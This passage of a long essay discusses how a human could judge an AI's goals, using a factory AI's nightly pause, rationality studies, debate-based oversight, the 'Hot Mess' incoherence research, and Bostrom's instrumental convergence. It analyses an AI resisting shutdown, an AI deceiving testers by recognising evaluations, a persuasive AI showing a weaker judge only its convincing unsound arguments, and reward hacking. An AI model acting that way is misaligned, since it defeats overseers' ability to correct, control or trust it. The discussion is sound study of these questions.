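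The economists concluded that it can be reasonable to break the principle. Their results show that some people reject it even after reading the case for it. But the results don't show that Allais had the better argument, since the argument for the principle persuaded a larger share of its readers than his did.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage by presenting the principle differently. They asked people whether they wanted it to apply to all their choices, and 83% did. Three quarters of these people then made choices that broke it. When they learned of the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% dropped the principle. The rest left at least some of the conflict unresolved.

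People therefore accept the principle more readily as a general rule than when they meet it beside a tempting gamble. Sobel's worry about the order in which an informed self learns things applies even to a lottery with 100 tickets. Practice doesn't settle the matter either, since List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, found some Allais-type choices among traders from the Chicago Board of Trade as well as among students.

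### What more able students choose

When most people reject the textbook answer to a problem, either the people or the textbook could be wrong. To help decide which, Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared people of different ability. They reasoned that people who understand a problem better should be more likely to get it right. If the more able students favour the textbook answer, that is some evidence that the textbook is right.

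They mostly measured ability by scores on the Scholastic Assessment Test (SAT), which American universities use for admissions. They set eight kinds of reasoning task across two experiments, one with about 180 students and the other with more than 500. On every task, students with higher SAT scores came closer to the textbook standard. The correlation between SAT score and overall performance in the larger experiment was 0.55, so the two measures shared about 30% of their variation. Some students with below-average scores also gave the textbook answer on each task, so it wasn't simply too hard for students with such scores.

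Other problems gave a more mixed picture:

| Problem | Textbook answer | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Being a bank teller is at least as likely as being a bank teller and a feminist | 29 of 150, with SAT scores 82 points higher on average than the rest |
| Cards, disputed version | Turn over the cards that could break the rule | 17 of 214, with scores 83 points higher |
| Cards, drinking-age version | The same | 143 of 215, with scores 36 points higher |
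| Disease test | About 2% | Lower scores than students who answered above 90% |
| Taxi | 41% | Lower scores than students who answered above 70% |

In the first problem, students read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice, then rank statements about her by probability. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but about four in five students ranked the feminist bank teller statement higher. In the card problems, students choose which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". To test "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other", they should turn over the A and the 7, but most people leave the 7 alone. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21.

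These results seem to support the textbook, but people who disagree with it may have understood the question differently. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" after "bank teller and feminist" may take it to mean that she isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reworded the statement to rule this out, the share of people making the apparent error fell from 85% to 57%. Stanovich and West still think the textbook reading is right, partly because the more able students favoured it.

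The disease problem reverses the pattern. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students were asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Those who answered above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10%.

The textbook's answer is correct, and anyone can check it by counting. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and 1 ill person will test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive is ill is about 1 in 51. An engineer who judged the answers by the ability of the students who gave them would have picked the wrong one.

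Stanovich and West suspected that the students who gave low answers hadn't worked them out properly. On other problems, these students were the least inclined to rely on statistics. A right answer can come from poor reasoning, which is another reason not to judge an answer by who gives it.

In the taxi problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and the rest are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. Out of 100 such cases, the witness would correctly report 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so the chance that the taxi was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. Critics have a stronger case here, because the share of blue taxis in the city may differ from their share in accidents, which the problem doesn't give. Explaining the textbook answer to students did little to persuade them on either problem.

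Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objected that there was little evidence that anyone could successfully use Stanovich and West's principle to choose between rival norms. Someone who accepts the textbook answer when able students agree with it, and doubts it when they don't, is treating ability as the authority. The disease problem shows that able students can be wrong about a question with a definite answer.

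Intelligence also explains only part of how well people reason. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and several kinds of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, which means intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation in that reasoning. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, ask whether rationality and intelligence are separate abilities, since tests of rationality usually give people new problems to solve, much as intelligence tests do.

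None of these studies asked people about their final goals, the things they want for their own sake. Even if every able student had accepted every textbook answer, the colleague would still have to show that agreement about probabilities carries over to final goals.

### Finding and checking

The engineer could examine the AI's reasons instead of asking how clever it is. She may be able to recognise a good reason that she could never have found.

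Suppose a weaker reasoner needs to know whether 8,051 is prime. If she tries dividing it by each prime in order, she will fail 22 times before she finds that 83 divides it. A better mathematician might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But if someone gives her 83 and 97, she can multiply them and see that 8,051 is not prime. She doesn't have to trust whoever found the factors or understand how they did it. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors could take a computer longer than anyone can wait, but checking them would still take only one multiplication.

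She can do this even if the AI is efficient relative to her, because once she has the factors, she doesn't need to predict its errors.

Many reasons for choosing a means can be checked in this way. If the AI says that a new timetable makes 20 more units and still meets every delivery, she can go through the timetable and count. If it says that a certain kind of vibration comes before breakdowns, she can look for that pattern in old records that the AI hasn't used. Even a mathematical proof that took years to find may take only an afternoon to follow if each step is small enough.

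It is usually harder to check that something doesn't exist than that it does. One pair of factors is enough to show that a number isn't prime, but to confirm by division that 8,053 is prime, the engineer would have to try all 24 primes up to 89. (Mathematicians have shorter proofs for large primes, but following them takes more mathematics.) Similarly, she can use a timetable to check that 20 extra units are possible, but not to rule out another timetable that would yield 30.

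Her own complaint about the AI is of this harder kind, because she would have to rule out every possible reason for wanting silence. The AI's task is easier because it would only have to give one reason. But she would still need a way to test that reason, and it is hard to say what test could replace multiplication for claims about ultimate worth.

Some claims about worth can be tested, in a way, because they appeal to something the listener already cares about. The argument against Parfit's Tuesday man does this. The AI might likewise connect silence to something the engineer values. If it told her that an endangered bat roosts in the hall between two and three, she could go and look. But silence would then be a means to the bat's survival, and the AI would have defended a different goal from the one she objected to.

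She might also come to value something new by experiencing it. People can recognize good music that they could never have composed. So the AI could invite her to spend a night in the silent hall. If she came out convinced, she might have found something of worth there, or she might just have enjoyed the quiet. If she came out bored, the AI could say that she wasn't able to appreciate it.

### When being convinced isn't a check

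An argument can convince the engineer without giving her anything to check. Suppose she accepts 90% of the AI's sound arguments, but also 60% of its unsound ones because they are well put. If half its arguments are sound, only 60% of those she accepts will be sound. If the AI becomes so persuasive that she accepts 99% of both kinds, her agreement will be no evidence that an argument is sound. When the AI gives her a pair of factors, she can multiply them, so she accepts every correct pair and rejects every wrong one, however persuasively the AI presents them.

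A more able reasoner therefore doesn't automatically make her a better judge. It may find better reasons, but it may also be better at making bad ones look good. It also chooses which arguments to show her, so out of 1,000 unsound arguments for silence, it could discard the 999 she would see through and show her the one she wouldn't.

Researchers in AI safety have proposed having two strong AIs argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. If one AI defends a timetable with 10,000 entries, its opponent can point out that lorry 12 is due at two docks at ten past four. The engineer can check that entry, even though she couldn't have gone through the whole timetable. If the opponent finds nothing wrong, that counts in the timetable's favour, as long as the opponent is good at finding errors and has a reason to report them. It counts for less if the opponent is a copy of the first AI and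 makes the same mistakes.

This works because the disagreement shrinks to something the judge can settle, but a disagreement about final goals may not. One AI claims that silence is good in itself, and the other claims that there is no reason to value it. They can correct any errors about the hall, the machines and the consequences and still disagree. The engineer would then have to rely on her own sense of what matters, which she was hoping to improve on.

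Researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. This is good evidence that humans can learn reasons that even the best of them had not found. But grandmasters already have most of the concepts they need, and they can test a new one by playing out the positions. The experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts nobody could teach. Like AlphaGo's games, it also provides no evidence about which goals are worth having.

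### Ants and humans

Some reasons may be impossible to explain to a weaker reasoner. Humans can't give a direct example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have aligned humans, so that the humans do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He then asks what the ants could sensibly tell the humans to do.

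In one version, the humans help only with things that ants understand. They build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They never study the world, so when the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do.

The ants could instead let the humans learn whatever they like but restrict them to giving advice. The humans eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection, and a fungus destroys the colonies. In another version, the humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the rest, which helps for a while, but they aren't allowed to develop a drug against the fungus.

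Letting the humans act without restrictions is no safer. Conitzer describes humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony. They set up vast anteater farms, release the animals beside the ants and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they cannot form the idea of an anteater farm. They will never know what happened to them, unlike the people who could see what the boat-racing program was doing.

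The case closest to Brandt and Railton is a council of humans who try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Its members argue about this, but they can't ask the ants and have to interpret the little that ants communicate. Conitzer doubts that the question has any meaning, because ants that could understand spaceships would have to be different from what they are. Rosati's objection to full information, that the informed self may have too little in common with the original, is strongest here. Conitzer adds that if the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

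It is debatable whether humans would ever be in the ants' position. Conitzer considers that AI might surpass humans everywhere but only by a little, so that talented people could still follow its reasons after years of study. Human language and culture might also let people understand more and more, perhaps with help from AI. He finds this more plausible than the claim that there is little room above human intelligence, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He points to quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after its development.

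An observer may be able to check a result even if no explanation of it would make sense to her. Physicists who find quantum theory baffling can still use its mathematics to predict the result of an experiment and then check the prediction. Researchers can test a drug without knowing how it works by giving it to some patients and not to others and comparing how many recover. An eleventh-century reader who couldn't follow the blueprint of an air conditioner could still have felt the cold air once someone had built it.

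The engineer still needs to recognise the result as the one she was after. She can count breakdowns, so she can test whether a pause prevents them, however strange the theory behind it. If the AI wants silence for its own sake, there is no further result to check. The AI might have a reason that humans could understand after learning a few new concepts, a reason that no human could ever understand, or no reason at all. If it tried to explain a reason she couldn't grasp, she would have no way to tell the explanation from gibberish.

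## How consistently capable AI systems behave

The engineer may never understand the AI's reasons, but she can check whether it acts consistently by running 30 copies of its software on the data from a single night. If all 30 stop the line at 2 a.m., something in the AI reliably causes this, whether a goal or a fixed mistake. If one copy stops the line, another halves its speed and a third orders 900 tonnes of sand, she has little reason to look for a goal behind their actions.

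People who worry about a paperclip maximizer imagine a machine that always pursues a single goal. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems become more like this as they become more capable.

### A survey about hot messes

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed instead that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory. To test it, he asked for the opinions of 14 people he knew who had backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning.

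Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe how the survey worked. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group judged how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of the participants his hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This was true of living creatures, AI models and institutions.

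In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Jakub objects that the sample was too small and that the trend might break down in more intelligent systems. He also doubts the coherence ratings, because the raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence.

The wording of the question may have caused some of that disagreement. A commenter on RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* noticed that the survey had mixed up having one simple goal with not working against oneself. A thermostat is easy to describe as pursuing one goal, so it comes out as more coherent than Google. But an agent can have many complicated goals without working against itself.

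Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that humans may rate cleverer creatures as less coherent because they understand fewer of the creatures' actions. A crow might pursue its goals as steadily as a sea anemone and still look more confused to a human. If so, any agent that reasons better than its observers will tend to seem incoherent to them, and the engineer should hesitate to call the nightly pause erratic.

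A separate problem is that people listing institutions tend to think of successful ones. An institution can succeed by being clever or by being well organised, so the badly organised ones on the list are likely to be clever, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general.

Other critics doubt that the result would be reassuring even if it were right. Jakub thinks that the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence, would still pursue useful intermediate aims effectively if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. He also quotes Lauro Langosco, who would rather ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Similarly, a commenter on RobertM's post argues that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but an orca would be much safer living next to the worm.

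### Two parts of an error

Sohl-Dickstein then worked with Hägele, Gema and others to replace opinions with measurements. They gave language models the same task many times and split the resulting error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

When the answer is a number, the error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

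Suppose the right answer is 0:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 or 6, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |
| −3 or 3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 and one that answers −3 or 3 equally often are both off by 3 every time. Averaging many answers would correct the second model's errors but not the first's.

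Most tasks in the study didn't have numerical answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to the options. If y is the right answer, f is the probabilities from one run, and f̄ is the average of f over many runs (a geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1), then the bias term is D(y‖f̄) and the variance is the average of D(f̄‖f). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Other distance measures gave similar results.

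In the programming tasks, automatic tests check the model's code, and each test counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a given test in a fraction q of the runs, the squared bias is (1 − q)², the variance is q(1 − q), and the error is 1 − q. The error-incoherence for that test is therefore q, the chance that a model that has failed the test would pass it on another try.

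### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated answers

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tests included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

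Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. On the programming tasks, it rose with the number of actions the model took. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

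Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

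Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to imitate a program that moves downhill in short steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They then ran each model from 4,096 different starting points. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but their average finishing point improved faster than the spread of their finishing points shrank, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. They take this to mean that the models learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

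Third, combining answers makes them more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. For the model that answers 0 or 6, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance from 9 to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.1, but the average would still be about 3. Using developers' settings to let models reason for longer also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4, but this made much less difference than the natural variation between short and long attempts.

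A factory can't easily use averaging as a remedy. The engineer could average 32 proposed timetables before the night begins, but once the line has been stopped, averaging can't undo that.

Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for goals that people train into a system by mistake. If the training objective is wrong, a more capable model may follow it more exactly, and the error will be mostly bias. One example is the boat-racing program that kept circling and crashing to score points.

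### Whether the measure deserves its name

Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose an early version of the factory's AI fails a safety test in all of 1,000 runs. Its error-incoherence is 0 because its behavior never varies. A later version fails in only 10 of the 1,000 runs, so its error-incoherence is 0.99. The engineer would prefer the later version, even though it scores as less coherent.

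RobertM gives a more extreme example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It makes very little error, but nearly all of that error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent. He sees no reason to conclude that such a model couldn't pursue goals against human interests. A rock would count as extremely coherent because it always does the same thing. He accuses the researchers of defining "incoherence" in a technical sense and then drawing conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning.

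One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of this. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and accepted that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. He distinguished their measure from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single attempt resemble each other, both of which people might also call coherence. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence".

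Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors varies its moves as much as it can, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This player would score badly on a measure that treats variation as incoherence, however well it understood the game.

The term "bias" can also mislead, because a model can fail consistently when it lacks an ability. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but RobertM argues that the smallest models in the downhill experiment failed because they lacked an ability. KataGo is a clearer example. At one setting, it lost 97.3% of its games against the adversary that surrounded its rings of stones. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, its error-incoherence was 0.027, though nobody thinks it was trying to lose. Similarly,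 the engineer would be wrong to take the regularity of the pause as proof that the AI wanted it.

RobertM also thinks the researchers gave too much weight to the cases where larger models scored as more incoherent. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. The results for size are mixed, as the researchers say in places.

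A commenter defended trying to learn about an AI's goals from how consistently it fails. An AI that planned very well but had picked up the wrong goal would usually know what best served that goal and do it, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that an AI isn't like this, though the commenter thought them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM answered that an AI which was deceiving its testers could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as they measured it. Running the same test 30 times wouldn't solve this problem if the AI could recognise that it was being tested.

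### Whether difficulty explains the results

Some critics doubt that the link with reasoning length is interesting. One commenter called it trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes but there is no reason for a misaligned goal to show up more on them, so the share of error due to mistakes must rise.

This assumes that mistakes are scattered, varying from one attempt to the next. A hard question can also lead to the same wrong answer every time, as the disease problem does when people ignore how rare the disease is. Such consistent mistakes count as bias, so the measurements could have shown bias rather than scattered mistakes.

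Difficulty doesn't explain the differences between attempts at the same question as easily. But a critic has suggested that these differences, too, may reflect the questions more than the models. For some questions, a short argument may make only one wrong answer seem plausible, while a longer argument could support any of three. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers even if the model reasoned just as steadily as in short ones. The researchers' data don't rule out this explanation.

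The cause may not matter much in practice, because when a model has reasoned for an unusually long time, there is reason to expect a different answer on another attempt either way. The cause matters more for predicting how other models will behave. The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable models. A model that reasons for days could be very erratic if long reasoning in itself makes models unsteady, but if the effect comes from multiple-choice questions, it might disappear in other kinds of work.

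AI companies also have a strong incentive to reduce such failures. Another commenter found the study's premise odd because the industry is trying to build systems that keep working towards one goal for longer and longer. That trend is compatible with the study's main finding, because a model might complete far more long tasks than its predecessor and still fail in a different way each time it failed.

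### More consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that larger language models have more consistent preferences between states of the world. Larger models were more decisive, which suggests that they had fewer gaps in their preferences. They also had fewer circular preferences, and the probability of finding one was below 1% in the largest models. A utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

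A model that tossed a coin for each comparison would choose in a circle 25% of the time. Three outcomes make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, and two of them are circles, one in each direction. The largest models' rate of 1% is far below this, so their choices were much more orderly than guesses.

The models' consistency is good evidence that their choices follow an ordering, but it doesn't show what the ordering is based on, so it doesn't establish that they cared about the outcomes. A model that always chose whichever description came first in the alphabet would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Ruling out such rules would require checking that the choices stayed the same when the wording changed, and that the models acted on them in tasks other than answering questions.

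### A language model in a maze

Consistent answers to questions also don't guarantee that a model will pursue a goal steadily. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to move one square at a time through a grid to a marked square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model could always see the whole grid, so it never had to explore or remember anything.

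The researchers compared each move with the best possible one. The model chose the best move less often, and its moves varied more between attempts, when grids were larger or had more walls. This resembles the finding that harder tasks lead to more scattered errors. But when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped its start and finish, they found no significant difference in the model's performance. This suggests it was responding to the layout of the task rather than to accidental features of the picture.

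They then put a key in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up 17% of the time, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

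From these last attempts alone, the model might seem to want keys for their own sake, but it may have learned that keys in games usually open something, or the key may have distracted it. Choosing between these explanations from behaviour requires assumptions about how well the model plans, so Arghal and colleagues also examined its internal activity. They trained small programs to read that activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so some moves that were wrong for the real grid may have been reasonable given what the model had represented.

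They also warn that an agent may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to reach it. They cite a 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for this by first assessing how well a model can do the separate parts of a task. If a model can judge the height of blocks and stack them, but builds a short tower when asked for a tall one, a lack of ability doesn't explain the result. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance.

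### How a model can be both steady and erratic

A model can have stable preferences and still pursue them erratically. Suppose the factory's AI chooses making 900 units over making 860 in 100 out of 100 trials. When the engineer asks it 100 times to plan a week with 40 deliveries, it produces 100 different timetables, and 30 of them lose units, each through a different oversight. Its preferences are not circular, but nearly all of its planning error is variance.

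The studies' results also agree in the one place where they come close to measuring the same thing. Stating a preference between two outcomes usually takes little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions with short reasoning. Their evidence of growing inconsistency comes instead from hard questions and long reasoning. It would be more informative to ask a model for its preferences, give it a long task in which it could act on them, and see whether its failures still served the preferences it had stated.

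### A target that someone has to choose

To calculate bias, researchers need to know what the model should have done. Hägele and colleagues used correct answers, software tests and the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function as targets. They had no such target for open-ended safety questions, so they could measure only how much the answers varied. They accept that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. Arghal and colleagues likewise had to choose the goal square before they could count a move as wrong.

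The engineer would also have to choose a target. Suppose she chooses maximum output. If the AI pauses every night, it loses 40 units each time, so the squared bias is 1,600, and the variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it paused at random on half the nights, it would lose 20 units on average. The squared bias and variance would both be 400, and the error-incoherence would be 0.5. This difference would help her tell a settled habit from an occasional glitch. But if she chose an hour of silence as the target, the AI that pauses every night would make no error. She can't determine from these measurements which target to use, which is what she and her colleague disagreed about.

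Mazeika and colleagues compare a model's preferences only with each other, so they don't need a target. But a paperclip maximizer would do perfectly on their tests. It ranks any two outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, so its preferences would never form a circle, and a utility function that counted paperclips would predict every choice it made.

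## Predicting an AI whose goals look senseless

The engineer still has to run the factory, whatever she decides to call the AI's pause. She needs to know what the AI will do next so that she can promise deliveries, decide whether to buy new bearings and guess what will happen if she cancels the pause. She may be able to predict what it will do even if its goal makes no sense to her.

Her predictions depend on how she explains the pause. The AI may have a hidden reason, such as preventing breakdowns that would reduce output. It may have silence as a final goal. Or it may have no stable goal, in which case the pause is just something it has been doing.

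| Explanation | Outcomes | Particular acts | New circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reason (it wants output) | High output over the year | It may pause, slow down or do something she hasn't thought of | It drops the pause once pausing no longer protects output |
| Strange final goal (it wants silence) | A quiet hall from two to three | Whatever keeps the hall quiet, which she may not foresee | If she blocks one way of quietening the hall, it finds another |
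| No stable goal | None that it reaches reliably | Roughly what her log shows, while conditions stay the same | Her log is a poor guide |

If the AI has a stable goal and plans well, the engineer can predict the results it will achieve better than the actions it will take. If it has no stable goal, she can only expect it to repeat the actions she has already seen.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

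It is possible to predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a chess game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their levels of skill apart. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict any particular move. But because of that belief, he does expect Kasparov to win, and a loss would count against it.

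In his other example, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house. To be this confident, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

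Yudkowsky could predict very little from the friend's skill alone. If the friend were secretly driving to a surprise party, he would get there by an equally unpredictable route, and Yudkowsky would miss his flight. If Kasparov had agreed to lose, his skill would help him lose convincingly. An observer who knows only that an AI is highly intelligent can predict that it will tend to get what it wants, but this is of little use until she knows what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that she can't infer this from its behaviour without assumptions about how it plans.

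One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can calculate its path, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another replied that the odds for each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas the odds for each of Kasparov's moves wouldn't predict the result of the game. This seems wrong, because the odds for every move in every position would also determine the odds of a win. A better answer is that the pinball doesn't get around obstacles. If the hole is blocked, the ball stops somewhere else, whereas someone driving to the airport takes another road when the usual one is closed.

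Another commenter compared the friend to a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, one can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are there. The commenter added that an outsider can recognise such a system because its actions vary but the result stays the same. The engineer would see this pattern if she blocked the AI's usual way of stopping the line and the hall still went quiet by some other means.

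Predicting the result is less useful in a factory than in chess. Kasparov can make only legal moves, so someone who has bet on the game doesn't need to care which ones he chooses. But the engineer cares how the AI achieves silence, because it might reschedule a delivery or cut the power to the fire alarms.

### Bostrom's three routes

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue, even if humans can't follow its reasoning.

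One way to predict such an AI is to rely on its designers' intentions. If they can build an AI that stably pursues the goal they chose, then people who know that goal can predict something about the AI before it exists. This works only if the designers succeed. The people who built the boat-racing program wanted it to finish the course, and anyone who relied on their intentions would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

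Another way to predict an AI's goals is through inheritance. A digital mind made as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after improvements had made it superintelligent. Bostrom advises caution because the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt those motives. The factory's AI isn't a copy of anyone, but the engineer could extend the idea and expect it to have roughly the same goals as the previous version of its software.

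She can also make some predictions without knowing the final goal. Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that certain instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An AI that wants a silent hall can't keep it silent once it is switched off, and an AI that wants output can't schedule production, so both have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

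Even a modest final goal can have such effects. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if acquiring more resources has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring them.

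Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An agent that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken all the resources within reach. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone like the trader with the money pump may not think it worth the effort to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs.

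The thesis doesn't predict particular acts either. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to think of clever and counterintuitive plans, which might even use undiscovered physics. The engineer might expect her AI to resist being switched off without knowing how it would resist. Its resistance also wouldn't help her explain the pause, since an AI that wanted output would have the same reason to resist as one that wanted silence.

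### Goertzel's dog

Goertzel compares the instrumental convergence thesis to a dog expecting humans, and all future super-dogs, to care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields. He thinks Bostrom's list of instrumental goals looks very much like ordinary human values, such as survival and power, put in more abstract words.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Goertzel's dog assumes that others share its final goals, whereas Bostrom asks what would be useful to agents with very different final goals. A dog that reasoned as Bostrom does could correctly predict that humans need food. But it probably wouldn't think of money, which helps with almost any human goal. Similarly, humans might correctly predict some of a superintelligence's instrumental goals and miss others that matter more.

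Goertzel also complains that nobody knows what share of possible agents Bostrom's "wide range" of final goals covers. It could be 90% or 0.01%. This is a serious problem for anyone using the thesis to make forecasts. The thesis gives the engineer a reason to check whether her AI would resist being switched off, but she can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

Goertzel doubts that self-preservation is universal. Suppose two powerful AIs compete, and one can build any successor it likes while the other insists that its successors be continuous with itself. The first has more designs to choose from, so Goertzel expects it to win. He expects an AI that insists on keeping a fixed utility function to lose for the same reason. Bostrom agrees that a software agent may not care whether a particular copy of itself survives, but he expects it to care about preserving its goals. An AI that wants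 silence gains nothing by its own standards if its successor wins the competition but makes noise. Goertzel's argument explains which AIs would survive such a competition better than it explains what any one of them has reason to do. It matters less for an AI that runs a single factory and has no rivals.

### What past behaviour guarantees

The engineer has a log of what the AI has done in familiar conditions, and she wants to know what it will do in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much a record of an agent's behaviour can guarantee about what it will do in new conditions.

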